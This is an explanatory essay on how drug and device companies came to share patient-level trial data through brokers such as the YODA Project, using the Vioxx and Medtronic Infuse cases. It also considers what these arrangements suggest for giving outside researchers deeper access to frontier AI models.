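# How drug companies came to share patient-level trial data with outside researchers, and what it suggests for access to AI models

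## Trial data, AI models and the problem of outside scrutiny

Clinical trial data sharing means letting researchers outside a drug or device company analyse the records of its trials. Until about 2011 companies seldom allowed this, and then only case by case. Since then several brokers have begun to operate between companies and researchers, including the YODA Project at Yale University, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com and Vivli. A broker here is an organisation that handles, and sometimes decides, requests for something another party owns. Regulators, above all the European Medicines Agency, have separately published companies' trial reports themselves.

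The arrangement has drawn interest outside medicine because other industries also own things that the public has reason to want examined. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at a given time, usually belongs to a single company, which also decides who may study it and how closely. The experience of the medical brokers offers some evidence about whether a broker could open such models to researchers.

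### What a clinical trial produces

A clinical trial tests a treatment on human volunteers. In the most reliable kind, researchers randomly assign some volunteers to the new treatment and the rest to a placebo or an existing treatment, then compare how the groups fare. A typical late-stage trial, with 2,000 patients and twelve months of follow-up, could generate up to 3 million data points, according to a 1999 estimate cited in *Researcher Access to Social Media Data* (Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen, 2024).

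*Discussion Framework for Clinical Trial Data Sharing* (2014), by a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body on health, describes what happens to those data. Clinic staff first record raw data such as blood pressure, laboratory values and scans. Some entries require a doctor's judgement, such as whether an electrocardiogram shows a heart attack. The trial's sponsor, the company or institution that ran it, enters the data in a database, checks for errors, and computes further variables, such as the change in a tumour's size between two scans. When the trial ends, the sponsor locks the file so that nobody can alter it. In a blinded trial, the sponsor adds the code showing who received which treatment only after locking the file. Statisticians then analyse the dataset according to a statistical analysis plan. They complete the plan before they see the treatment code, because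 otherwise they could try several methods and keep the one that gave the result they wanted.

Several reports draw on that dataset. A journal article uses only part of it. A public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States, carries a short summary of the main outcomes and side effects. The sponsor also writes a clinical study report for regulators, which is often thousands of pages long and includes the methods, the full tables and sometimes narratives about individual participants.

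| Record | What it contains | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and statistical analysis plan | The trial's questions, eligibility rules, outcomes and methods | Whether the published analysis is the one the sponsor planned |
| Summary results | Totals, averages and comparisons for the whole trial | Whether the sponsor reported the trial at all, and its headline findings |
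| Clinical study report | Detailed methods and results, with appendices | Whether the article left out outcomes or harms, and what regulators had before them |
| Patient-level data | The de-identified record of each participant | Whether the results hold up on reanalysis, alone or pooled with other trials |
| Raw data | Original forms, scans and measurements | Whether staff recorded and classified events correctly |

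Only the types of data in the last two rows allow new analysis of individual patients. Patient-level data are of limited use alone, since a researcher without the protocol and analysis plan may not know how the sponsor defined a variable or why it excluded a patient. Raw data are the most detailed, but *Sharing Clinical Trial Data* (2015), the Institute of Medicine committee's final report, concluded that sharing them would be too burdensome in most cases.

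### Why companies kept the records to themselves

Privacy is the easiest of the companies' reasons to sympathise with. De-identification means removing details that point to a person, such as name, birth year and postal code, but the remaining record still describes one individual. If it shows a woman with a rare blood disorder who had a stroke in a particular month, someone who knows her may recognise her without the name. The Institute of Medicine committee explained that the risk of re-identification depends on the type of data, the setting in which they are released and what other information someone could combine with them; for whole-genome data, de-identification and secure storage together may not protect people enough.

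A platform that controls access to its data can anonymise the data less heavily, which leaves researchers with a more useful version. Stolk and Huiskes-Berends (2024) make this point in *A landscape analysis for responsible transparency and clinical data disclosure*, a report that the drug industry's associations commissioned. Much of the later argument over brokers is about this trade-off between access controls and anonymisation.

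Companies also feared that sharing data would help their competitors. A protocol can show a rival how a firm designs its studies, and a clinical study report may contain commercially confidential information, meaning content whose disclosure would harm the firm's business. The main US drug lobby, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), made the strongest form of this argument in a 2015 letter that Morten and colleagues quote. It warned that mandatory sharing would leave trade secrets poorly protected and eventually harm patients, because companies would have less reason to develop new treatments.

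Companies also withheld data to protect their reputations, a motive they had less reason to advertise. Morten and colleagues write that before 2007 companies picked their most favourable data for the medical literature. Plaintiffs' lawyers, as well as scientists, might ask for the rest. Sponsors also worried that outsiders would publish faulty reanalyses, and academic investigators worried that others would mine their own data before they had finished with it themselves. Vivli's *Shaping the next 10 years in Data Sharing* (2023), the proceedings of a 2023 meeting, reports that Jeffrey Drazen, a journal editor who sat on the Institute of Medicine committee, said many of these fears had not come true. He noted that very few researchers had used shared data to redo an original analysis and dispute it. This is more reassuring for sponsors than for anyone who wanted the data shared so that results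 would be checked.

### What secrecy cost: Vioxx

Vioxx was Merck's brand name for rofecoxib, a painkiller that doctors prescribed for arthritis because it did less damage to the stomach than older drugs. The US approved it on May 21, 1999, and Merck withdrew it on September 30, 2004. In between, doctors prescribed it to more than 80 million patients, according to *Author's Reply* (Kravitz, 2006).

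An early warning came from VIGOR, a Merck-sponsored trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in November 2000. Patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks, which the article presented as a benefit of naproxen, although the trial had no placebo group to test this. Five years later, the journal's editors reported in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the article had left out three heart attacks, all among patients on Vioxx. Including them raised the Vioxx count from 17 to 20, against 4 on naproxen, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00. The editors had known of the extra cases since 2001, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published updated figures, but had assumed that the authors learned of them too late to include them. A memorandum subpoenaed in the Vioxx lawsuits showed that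 at least two authors knew about four and a half months before publication. Merck replied that the three heart attacks occurred after the trial's pre-specified cut-off date.

The articles on two trials in patients with Alzheimer's disease gave the numbers of deaths but no statistical test of them, and called the drug "well tolerated". Merck's pooled analysis from April 2001 showed a significant increase in deaths. According to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*, Merck did not tell the FDA about this analysis or publish it promptly.

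Nobody outside the company could combine all the trials until lawsuits forced it to release the data. Joseph Ross of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine and five colleagues then pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials with 20,152 participants, adding each trial at the date it finished, to see when the danger would have become visible. According to Mount Sinai's announcement, *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner*, the pooled data gave cause for concern by December 2000 and showed a 35 percent higher risk of death or a cardiovascular event by June 2001, rising to 43 percent by the time of the withdrawal. Six of the trials had never been published. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reported that those six included 36 percent of the patients in the placebo-controlled trials that preceded APPROVe, the study that led to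 the drug's withdrawal.

Merck called the methods flawed and the conclusions wrong, and all six authors had been paid consultants for people suing the company. In December 2000 the pooled risk was already about double, but on so few events that chance could explain it, and the June 2001 result only just reached the usual threshold of statistical significance. Still, regulators and doctors do not need proof to start asking questions, and other sources of evidence were slower. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* found that the association in British patient records became statistically significant only after the drug had been on the market for three years.

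The best-known estimate of the harm comes from David Graham, then at the FDA's Office of Drug Safety. Using a Californian health insurer's records, Graham and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, found that the odds of serious coronary heart disease were 1.59 times as high on Vioxx as on celecoxib, a similar drug, and 3.58 times as high at high doses. To estimate the national toll, they instead took the relative risks of heart attack from two Merck-sponsored trials, 5 at high doses and 2 at standard ones, applied them to the ordinary rate of heart attacks, and scaled the result to some 107 million US prescriptions. This gave 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases of serious coronary heart disease, many of them probably fatal. The range seems to reflect only uncertainty about the ordinary rate. If they had used their own odds ratio for standard doses,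 1.47 against celecoxib, their estimate of the excess among patients on those doses would have been about half as large.

Secrecy explains only part of that toll. The VIGOR result was public from November 2000, though with omissions, and doctors kept prescribing the drug. Merck's spokesman Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false". The case does show which records would have helped. The FDA's published figures were enough to reveal the three missing heart attacks, but pooling the trials required patient-level data, a third of it from studies that no outsider had seen.

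### What moved the industry, 2013 to 2015

Like Vioxx, the antidepressant paroxetine added to the pressure that led Congress in 2007 to make companies post summary results. Doctors had prescribed paroxetine to teenagers based on a misleading article. A long dispute over the flu drug Tamiflu kept the subject in the news. In January 2013 a British-led campaign, AllTrials, began pressing sponsors to register every trial, past and present, and to publish its methods and summary results, but did not ask for patient-level data.

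The European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs for the European Union, went further. In 2013 it proposed that, as soon as it had ruled on a drug, it would release both summary and patient-level data to any requester whose identity it knew, with personal identifiers and commercially confidential information removed. That July, RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported on leaked documents showing that PhRMA and its European counterpart, the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), planned to enlist patient groups against the proposal.

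Within days the two associations changed course. On July 24, 2013, EFPIA and PhRMA announced joint principles under which their members would share data themselves (EFPIA, 2013). A PhRMA representative told Pharmacy Times that these were "a responsible alternative to the EMA proposal". Companies would control access, with researchers applying to them instead of getting the data from the regulator, as the EMA had proposed. The principles took effect on January 1, 2014. They covered patient-level data, protocols and clinical study reports, but only for new medicines that won US and EU approval after that date (EFPIA, 2014). This excluded nearly every drug that patients were then taking.

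PhRMA's *Principles for Responsible Clinical Trial Data Sharing* also allowed a company to refuse to share data if there was a "reasonable likelihood" that someone could re-identify patients, or if consent forms or contracts barred the company from passing the data to third parties. Doshi (2013), in *EFPIA-PhRMA's principles for clinical trial data sharing have been misunderstood*, complained that the press had made the principles sound more progressive than they were, in particular by reporting that every member company had agreed to let an independent panel judge requests.

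Independent judgement was what the Institute of Medicine committee asked for in January 2015. Where anyone reviews requests at all, the Institute of Medicine recommended, it should be an independent review panel with lay members in place of the sponsor, because a sponsor's conflict of interest would breed mistrust. Researchers should sign a data use agreement, a contract on what they may do with the data, and the holders should publish how many requests they received, how many they approved and why they refused the others. The committee also set out a timetable:

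- summary results within 12 months of a trial's completion;
- the data behind a published article within 6 months of publication;
- the full dataset, with protocol, analysis plan and code, within 18 months of completion;
- for an approved product, the same package plus a redacted clinical study report, 30 days after approval or 18 months after completion, whichever came later.

The timetable applied to new trials. The committee urged sponsors to share data from older trials if the findings affected patients' care, but left the decision to them. It also conceded that no authority could enforce its recommendations on everyone, and hoped instead to set a professional standard. It noted that a small group of sponsors, funders and investigators was paying the costs of sharing at the time.

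Medical journals had something closer to a sanction, because researchers need to publish in them. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, had refused since 2005 to consider trials that were missing from a public register. From July 2018 its members also required each trial article to carry a data-sharing statement, and trials that began enrolling on or after January 1, 2019 had to include a sharing plan in their registration. Authors must say whether they will share patient-level data, which data, when, with whom and by what mechanism. They may decline to share, but "undecided" is not an acceptable answer, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Individual Patient-Level Data Sharing for Continuous Learning*.

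By the end of this period, companies had to post summary results for many trials but had only promised to share patient-level data with outside researchers. The brokers developed while this sharing was still voluntary.

### The same problem with AI models

As with drugs, the company that sells a frontier AI model also produces much of the evidence about its safety, which is why outsiders want to examine these models. A few companies hold them and run them on their own computers. Most other people have only query access, which means they can send a model inputs and read its outputs. This is better in one respect than having only the summary results of a drug trial, because people with query access can run new experiments. But they can't tell from the outputs alone how the model produced them, what material it learned from, or how it would behave after further training.

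Work on those questions needs deep access, a term for everything beyond queries. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) sorts the kinds of access into five groups. The first is sampling, which at its simplest is query access but can also include seeing the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word. The second is fine-tuning, or further training of the finished model. The third is inspection of the model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine its output) and activations (the intermediate values it computes for a particular input). The fourth is modification, which means changing those values and observing what happens. The fifth is information about how the model was made, such as its training data, snapshots from different stages of training, and sister models that differ in size or in later training.

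Bucknall and Trager surveyed published papers and interviewed AI researchers to learn what access different kinds of research needed. Tests of what a model can do mostly required sampling from it, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain why a model behaves as it does, often needed to inspect and modify its internals. Some researchers had dropped projects because the behaviour they wanted to study appeared only in the most capable systems, to which they did not have deep enough access. Others could observe an effect but not explain it, because they lacked basic facts about how the company had built the model. These findings date from October 2023, the time of GPT-4, and new access schemes have appeared since, but the five groups are still a useful guide.

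Not all of companies' reasons for restricting access to their models are commercial. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the owner's restrictions or train those restrictions away. A researcher allowed to fine-tune a model could also train it to help with things its owner had trained it to refuse. The danger to third parties is broader than with trial data, where the main risk is to participants' privacy, because people could misuse a capable model to harm others.

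Bucknall and Trager proposed that companies build research interfaces with deeper access for "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects". Someone has to decide which researchers and projects qualify. If the company decides, it can turn away the people most likely to embarrass it, and outsiders will suspect it of doing so even when it does not. The Institute of Medicine committee foresaw the same mistrust if trial sponsors ruled on requests for their own data. The company could avoid the decision by publishing the model's parameters, but it could never take them back. One possible solution is a broker, an organisation with no stake in the findings. It could vet researchers and their proposals, bind the researchers by contract, and supervise the computers they work on, so that they could study a model closely without ever holding a copy.

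## Medtronic's bone graft protein: two commissioned reanalyses

The first broker grew out of a dispute over one product. Medtronic, a medical device company, sells Infuse, which contains a genetically engineered human protein called rhBMP-2 that makes bone grow. Surgeons use it in spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae to relieve back pain. The older method takes bone from the patient's hip, which causes a second wound and more pain. In July 2002 the FDA approved Infuse for one type of fusion, in which the surgeon reaches the lower spine through the abdomen. Doctors may legally use an approved product in other ways. The Star Tribune's *Medtronic's lost Infuse study, a question of risk* cites research that found at least 85 percent of some 340,000 US operations with such proteins between 2003 and 2007 were for uses the FDA had not reviewed.

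### Doubts about the published trials

Medtronic had sponsored the main trials, and the articles about them made the protein look very safe. Aspenberg (2011), in *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery*, noted that 13 industry-sponsored trials with 780 patients had reported no drug-related complications. But in July 2008 the FDA had warned of life-threatening complications after neck operations, based on at least 38 reports of swelling that pressed on airways or nerves.

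In June 2011 the *Spine Journal* devoted a whole issue to the problem. Its main article, *A critical review of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein* (2011), by the Stanford surgeon Eugene Carragee and two colleagues, reexamined the sponsored trials. The journal concluded that the true risk of harm was perhaps 10 to 50 times the original estimates. That month the US Senate Finance Committee began asking Medtronic for documents. The committee later found that the company had helped draft and edit articles by physicians it was paying. RAPS reported that Medtronic had paid such physicians about $210 million since 1996.

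In August 2011 Medtronic announced a $2.5 million grant to Yale University for two independent reviews of the product. Accounts differ on whose idea this was. The National Academy of Medicine's *Case Study* (2022) says Medtronic approached Yale. It draws on an interview with Joseph Ross, who had led the pooling of the Vioxx trials and then moved to Yale. The Yale Daily News' *Model urges drug transparency* (2011) credits Harlan Krumholz, the Yale cardiologist who led the project, with persuading the company. Either way, Medtronic volunteered while senators, prosecutors and spine surgeons were already pressing it for answers.

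### Who chose, who paid and who kept out

Krumholz and his colleagues called their scheme the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project. The company would give its data to Yale, which would commission two research teams to analyse them separately. Once both teams had published, other researchers could apply for the same data. Medtronic promised all patient-level data from its sponsored trials of the protein, published or not, and every adverse event report filed with the FDA, according to Healio's *Medtronic engages Yale University to oversee independent reviews* (2011).

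Yale invited proposals in September 2011, scored them, and picked teams from Oregon Health & Science University and the University of York in England. Both specialized in systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question. Yale gave them the same aims and funding, but each wrote its own protocol, and neither saw the other's methods or results until publication. Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) report in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* that in December 2011 the teams received patient-level data from 17 trials with 2,091 participants, 1,077 of whom had received the protein. The teams also got trial protocols, internal reports, guides to the variables and 1,229 adverse event reports.

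Medtronic's role was narrow. According to *Yale-Medtronic Experience*, a presentation Kuntz gave as the company's chief scientific officer, its staff could discuss with Yale how the trials were run, what the data contained and what unclear entries meant. They could not discuss the choice of review teams, the methods of evaluation or the criteria. The teams sent their questions through a Yale coordinator and never dealt with Medtronic directly. Medtronic de-identified the data but left in the dates of care, because the teams would need them to interpret the records. An outside statistician certified that the remaining risk of re-identification was minimal.

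The separation was incomplete. A Medtronic representative was among the reviewers who commented on the draft reports in 2012, so the company could dispute the findings while they were still in draft. Low and colleagues also write that the funders had no financial interest in the product, which is true of Yale but hardly of Medtronic, which supplied the money. Krumholz told the Yale Alumni Magazine, in *Sunshine in medical research*, that anyone who distrusted the findings because Yale took Medtronic's money could check the data for themselves.

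### Two answers from the same data

Both papers appeared in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on June 18, 2013. Simmonds and colleagues wrote the York paper, *Safety and effectiveness of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 for spinal fusion*, and Fu and colleagues wrote the Oregon paper. Each team did a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials, and relied on the same 11 randomised trials from Medtronic. York also obtained patient-level data from a trial that Medtronic had not funded and added it to the analysis of benefits. Oregon knew of that trial but did not ask its investigators for the data.

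York and Oregon differed more in how they combined the trials. York pooled all types of fusion surgery. For benefits, it calculated the protein's effect within each trial and then averaged across trials. It had checked for differences between surgical approaches and found no evidence of any. Oregon thought the approaches were too different to mix, so it analysed each one separately, fitting a single statistical model to all the patient records for that approach. It judged that only two of the four approaches had enough trials to pool. These were fusion from the front, which the FDA had approved, and fusion from the back and side, which the FDA had not approved.

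The table compares the protein with the control treatment, which in most trials was a graft from the patient's own hip. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. If a range includes "no difference", chance could explain the result.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 12% more likely (2% to 23% more) | Front: 5% more likely (12% less to 24% more). Back and side: 16% more likely (4% less to 41% more) |
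| Physical health score, out of 100 | 1.9 points better (0.6 to 3.2 better) | Front: 3.7 points better (0.9 to 6.5 better). Back and side: 1.1 points better (0.6 worse to 2.9 better) |
| Risk of cancer by 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 times as high (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Risk of cancer by 48 months | 1.98 times as high (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 times as high (0.84 to 3.95) |

York's fusion figure comes from *rhBMP-2 increases fusion rates*, the summary by the Congress of Neurological Surgeons, which lists 1,408 patients. The other figures come from Low and colleagues.

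The York team concluded that the protein made fusion more likely but reduced pain too little to matter to patients, and that it caused more pain in the first weeks after surgery. The Oregon team was more critical, finding "no proven clinical advantage over bone graft", possible important harms, and no clear reason to use the product in spinal fusion.

The two teams' estimates differ less than their conclusions. Oregon's estimate for fusion from the back and side, 16 percent, is higher than York's 12 percent, but Oregon split the trials by type of operation, which left fewer patients in each group and made its estimates less certain. For surgery from the front, Oregon found statistically significant gains in physical health and disability. The teams mostly disagreed about whether to pool different operations and how to describe a benefit that was small in both analyses.

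Both teams estimated that the risk of cancer by 48 months was nearly twice as high with the protein, but there were so few cases that the true risk might be no higher. Only the Oregon team reported the risk at 24 months. That increase was statistically significant, but the team urged caution because the cancers were of many different kinds. It also found more wound complications and more trouble swallowing after neck surgery. The overall risk of any adverse event was similar with the protein and with hip bone, and between 77 and 93 percent of patients had one within two years.

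Readers saw the early cancer result only because Yale commissioned Oregon as well as York. If Yale had relied on Oregon alone, they would have read that the protein did not improve fusion. This kind of check is rare, since a single team does the work in nearly all meta-analyses. But a second team can test only the first team's choices, and it can't repair the data. Both teams worked from trials in which the people assessing outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received and investigators had recorded harms poorly.

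The reviews also did not end the argument over Infuse. In *First of Its Kind Independent Review of INFUSE Bone Graft* (2013), Medtronic stressed that both teams had found clinical success equivalent to that of hip bone, and said the data did not support a causal link with cancer. Carragee felt vindicated, according to MPR News' *Reviewers* (2013). Surgeons had already cut back on Infuse before the reviews came out, with annual sales falling from nearly $900 million to $528 million over the previous two years.

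### What the journal articles had left out

The teams could also compare the articles with the data behind them. The York team found that 11 of Medtronic's 17 trials had been published. The gaps in publication made little difference to the findings on effectiveness, and analyzing the published results gave almost the same estimate for pain as analyzing the patient-level data.

The patient-level data added a great deal to what was known about harms. The University of York's *Adverse events under-reported* (2013) found that the published literature contained about 18.5 percent of the adverse events recorded in the randomised trials, and only 10.5 percent for Infuse in its licensed form. An adverse event is any medical problem after treatment, whatever its cause, so an article would not be expected to list them all. But several articles reported only events that were "serious", "related" or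 "unanticipated" without defining those words, so readers could not tell what was missing. Oregon went further, concluding that the early articles had misrepresented both benefits and harms through selective reporting, duplicate publication and under-reporting.

York also compared the articles with Medtronic's confidential clinical study reports and found considerably more information on adverse events in the reports. Someone checking only whether the articles had left out harms could have learned much of the answer from those reports, with far less work than reanalysing the records of 2,091 patients. The patient-level data were more useful for applying the same definitions across trials.

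### The records that Yale's teams never saw

Between 2006 and 2008, Medtronic collected the medical records of 3,647 Infuse patients at 26 sites, hoping to win approval for wider use. The Star Tribune revealed in 2016 that the company had closed this project in 2008 without reporting the complications in those records to the FDA. Medtronic says that its staff misfiled the data and found them again only in 2013. Krumholz told the newspaper that he learned of the data when the two teams had nearly finished. He never saw the database, and decided not to offer it to the teams because they were working on conventional clinical trials.

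Medtronic (2016) replied that the records were outside the scope of the reviews, showed no new types or unusual numbers of adverse events, and had gone to the FDA in a 76-page table. The FDA later released the injury reports. The Star Tribune's *Lost Medtronic data showed serious risks with Infuse surgical implant* (2018) reports that they covered 1,039 operations with complications. Of these, 118 were on the neck, and 39 of those patients had developed severe difficulty swallowing.

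Medtronic does not seem to have broken the letter of its promise, which covered clinical trials and reports already filed with the FDA, because the missing records were neither. But the great majority of the operations they recorded were for unapproved uses, for which there was the least trial evidence. Yale had full control over who analysed the data but depended on the company to disclose what data existed. Any broker that relies on an owner's inventory has this weakness, however independent its reviewers are.

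### The open offer

After the two papers were published, Yale invited other researchers to apply for the trial data. Medtronic had been nervous about this stage. In his presentation, Kuntz asked whether requesters would seek the truth or serve some "perverse special interest", whether they would be competent, and whether each should be limited to one question.

Researchers made only four requests for the Medtronic data, according to Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018) in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*. Yale approved all four and sent the researchers password-protected files, with no reported case of anyone passing the data on. Two projects led to journal articles. The other two teams gave up because they lacked time or had other commitments. No request arrived after January 2014, about seven months into the offer, and Medtronic withdrew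 the offer in summer 2015.

Krumholz had suggested that sceptics could check the commissioned findings, but neither completed project did so. One was about whether it matters to patients if an X-ray shows that the bones have failed to fuse. The other began as a master's thesis at Oregon, supervised by Fu, who had led the Oregon review. *Meta-analysis of the influence of patient characteristics on the effectiveness and harms* (Laurie, 2014) used ten of the trials to examine which patients benefited most. Among smokers, the odds of fusion at 24 months were 4.9 times as high with the protein as with hip bone; among non-smokers, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is a useful lead for future trials, but it came from inside one of the two teams that already had the data.

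Some of this is easy to explain, since two expert teams had just answered the obvious question and the data concerned one product that mattered mainly to spine specialists. The trials also lacked a common format, so researchers had to recode files before combining them. Outside groups had to fit the work around their other projects, and two of the four could not. Both articles came out in 2016, after the offer had closed.

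Still, the open offer alone probably would not have produced an answer about Infuse. The answer came because Yale had money to commission two teams, set them the disputed question and held them to a timetable. The offer also could not show whether researchers would make more use of a broker with many products to choose from, as Yale became once Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014.

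## Johnson & Johnson and the YODA Project: a university decides

Johnson & Johnson brought Yale a far larger collection of trials than Medtronic had. The company makes drugs and medical devices, and at the time it also sold consumer products. Yale had commissioned reanalyses of Medtronic's data, but for Johnson & Johnson it instead judged requests from researchers who chose their own questions.

### What the company agreed to

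Johnson & Johnson signed its agreement with the YODA Project in 2014. Janssen, the company's drug business, announced that Yale would review every request for its trial data and make the final decision. It said no company had ever given this power to a completely independent third party. The drug industry's joint principles left such decisions to each company.

Yale insists on full authority over the request process, the criteria for access and each approval or rejection, as Ross and colleagues wrote in their 2018 review of the project. Researchers therefore sign their contract with Yale, not the company. In one version of that contract, excerpted in Law Insider's *Common use of Data Platform Clause in Contracts*, Yale states that it has "full authority to grant access" to the data.

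Johnson & Johnson pays for the project. It gives Yale a research grant to run it, prepares the data, and licenses the computer system where researchers analyse them. Researchers pay nothing. Ross and colleagues doubted that this model could last if sharing spread to smaller companies and universities. They suggested that researchers could apply for grants to cover the costs, but were unsure whether that would work when research money was already scarce.

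The offer opened in October 2014 with drug trials and added devices in 2015 and consumer products in 2017. It excludes Phase I trials, the small early tests that often use healthy volunteers. Vivli's *Our Members* lists the other conditions. For a drug trial to qualify, Janssen must hold the marketing authorisation, regulators in the United States and the European Union must have approved the drug for the use the trial tested, and the trial must have ended at least 18 months ago. The delay lets the trial's investigators publish first. A device must have been approved in 2014 or later, and its trial must have begun in 2007 or later.

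The company included older drugs, which made its offer much wider than the industry principles required. But the approval condition excludes trials of uses that regulators rejected or that the company never submitted for approval, even if those uses are common, as with Infuse.

### From inquiry to contract

A researcher begins with Yale's public list of trials, which links each one to its registry entry and publications and shows which documents are available. Of the 270 trials listed in August 2018, 246 came with the data as the trial staff collected them. Only 5 came with an analysis dataset, which includes the variables the sponsor computed from those data. The other 19 had no patient-level data. Most researchers therefore have to rebuild the sponsor's variables from the protocol and the analysis plan before they can check a published result.

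If a trial is not on the list, the researcher can send an inquiry. By August 2018 Yale had received 161 inquiries, and the median time to a reply was 15 days. The answered inquiries concerned 207 different trials, of which 83 were unavailable. Ross and colleagues gave these reasons, and some trials had more than one:

- 26 trials were still running or had ended less than 18 months earlier;
- 25 were out of scope, for example because they were Phase I trials;
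- 17 were waiting for regulatory approval of the product;
- 11 involved a partner company that had not agreed to share;
- 5 had no documents in English;
- 2 fell under an agreement that required the researcher to ask the partner company directly;
- 1 had data that the company could not convert to electronic form.

Nobody was denied access to a trial because the company could not de-identify the data well enough, although privacy had been one of the industry's main arguments against sharing. About half of the reasons trials were unavailable were temporary. Anyone who wants a trial that is out of scope can ask Yale to consider it by sending an abstract explaining its scientific importance, but only one person had done so.

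If the trial is available, the researcher registers and submits a full proposal. The lead researcher must belong to an institution that can oversee research and sign a contract, such as a university, hospital or government agency, which in practice excludes people working alone. Everyone with a substantial role declares conflicts of interest and takes a short course on the data use agreement. The proposal includes the trials and variables wanted, the outcomes to be measured, the statistical methods, a timetable and a plan for publishing.

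Several clinical researchers at the YODA Project then review the proposal without seeing who sent it or who is funding the work. They ask whether it clearly describes a scientific purpose, whether the work would add to general medical knowledge, whether the requested data could answer the question, and whether summary results would be enough. They do not examine the methods in technical detail, and the team does not need to include a statistician. If they cannot judge a proposal's merit, they ask outside experts with no ties to the project or the company, and then consult the project's steering committee of independent clinical researchers and ethicists. Yale School of Public Health's guide *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, updated in January 2026, describes this last step.

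The company also checks each request, again without seeing names. Its staff look at whether the data are ready to share, whether the needed variables exist, and whether the company is already doing a similar analysis. Overlap with the company's own work is not a reason to refuse a request, but Yale tells the researcher about it. In one case, a researcher wanted to study why patients with advanced genitourinary cancers had failed the screening for trials. The company found that its staff had not recorded a reason for every patient. Yale told the researcher, who went ahead anyway. Another researcher asked for all 123 trials then on the list, and narrowed the request after learning that preparing them would take more than six months.

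Hiding names from the company matters because its staff might recognise a competitor, a known critic or someone who has testified against it. People who know the field may still guess who wrote a specialised proposal. Yale later posts approved proposals in full, including the names. It also posts its own reviews and decisions, any outside reviews and the company's assessments.

The researcher's institution then signs a data use agreement. Such contracts can go through many drafts, so Yale wrote three standard versions, for researchers in the United States, those in the US government and those abroad, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022). Clinical Research News' *Johnson & Johnson Invests More Data In YODA Project* (2017) reported that reviewers read proposals within two weeks, but that final approval and access could still take up to three months, depending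 on how long the applicant's institution spent on the agreement. Yale now aims to decide within 30 days and to provide the data within 30 days of receiving the signed contract.

Under the agreement, researchers must keep the data confidential and use it only for the project they proposed. They must not pass it on or try to identify participants. Access lasts for a year, and Yale can renew it. Researchers must tell the company about any notable safety finding, because US law requires manufacturers to report such findings to regulators.

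Yale also forbids using the data for commercial purposes or in litigation. Ross and colleagues conceded that what counts as commercial use is unclear. The ban on litigation is clearer, but it would have affected the Vioxx case, in which Ross and his co-authors had been paid consultants for people suing Merck. Under the rules of the project he now co-directs, a team could pool such trials for a journal article but not use the data to help anyone sue.

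When a project ends, the researchers must make their findings public, preferably in a peer-reviewed journal. Even if they publish nothing, they must send Yale a summary of the results or tell it that they did not finish, and Yale posts what they send. They also send Yale each manuscript before publication. The company has no right to influence the content or decide whether it is published, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Data Sharing for Research*, a 2023 case study based on what company and YODA representatives said. The researchers can go back to the data for another five years to answer questions about their paper, but they need new approval for any new analysis.

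### Working in the secure environment

Yale had sent Medtronic's data to researchers as password-protected files, which was cheap and let them use any software they owned. Johnson & Johnson's data stay on a secure remote computer system, where approved researchers can analyze them. Researchers can take away their results but not the patient records.

This protects the data, but it made the early projects harder. Researchers could use only the software licensed for the system, which at first came from the statistics company SAS. They told Yale that the system was hard to navigate and slow to learn. Programs sometimes crashed, which logged users out and lost their work. In Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025), an interview with Ross and Johnson & Johnson's Karla Childers, Ross recalled that the system also had too few "seats" and too little storage. The contract excerpted by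 Law Insider limited access to three researchers per project unless Yale agreed to more.

Combining trials from different companies was even harder. Of the first 100 requests, 45 involved a meta-analysis, and many such projects need data from several sponsors. Researchers had trouble loading other trials into the system, and some had to use summary results instead, which removed much of the benefit of patient-level data.

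A researcher who cannot work this way can ask for an exception. The request must explain why no other data would do, why the system cannot handle the analysis, and how the team would protect the data elsewhere. Yale considers an exception only after trying to make the project work inside the system, and does not approve every one. By August 2018, researchers had withdrawn or Yale had closed eight requests, three of them because the researchers could not download the data.

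Yale has since changed the underlying platform, and Ross said in 2025 that it could accommodate every researcher, although demand for software and storage kept growing. The system now includes Stata and R, two widely used statistics programs, and researchers can upload other datasets with approval.

Researchers can also combine Johnson & Johnson's data with other companies' data on Vivli, a platform that many sponsors share. Yale still decides on requests for Johnson & Johnson's trials there. *Sex-based prognosis in industry-sponsored advanced solid tumor trials*, a 2026 paper, used data from Janssen and eight other companies in this way. Yale had registered the request in 2022, so the project took about four years even though it overcame the problem of combining data.

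*The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project* (Ross, 2024), a talk on the project's first ten years, reports no known breaches of patient privacy and no use of the data commercially or in a lawsuit. The secure system may be part of the reason. But the Medtronic researchers, who held the files themselves, are not known to have passed anything on either. There were only four Medtronic projects, too few to show how much protection the system adds.

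### Few refusals, many unfinished projects

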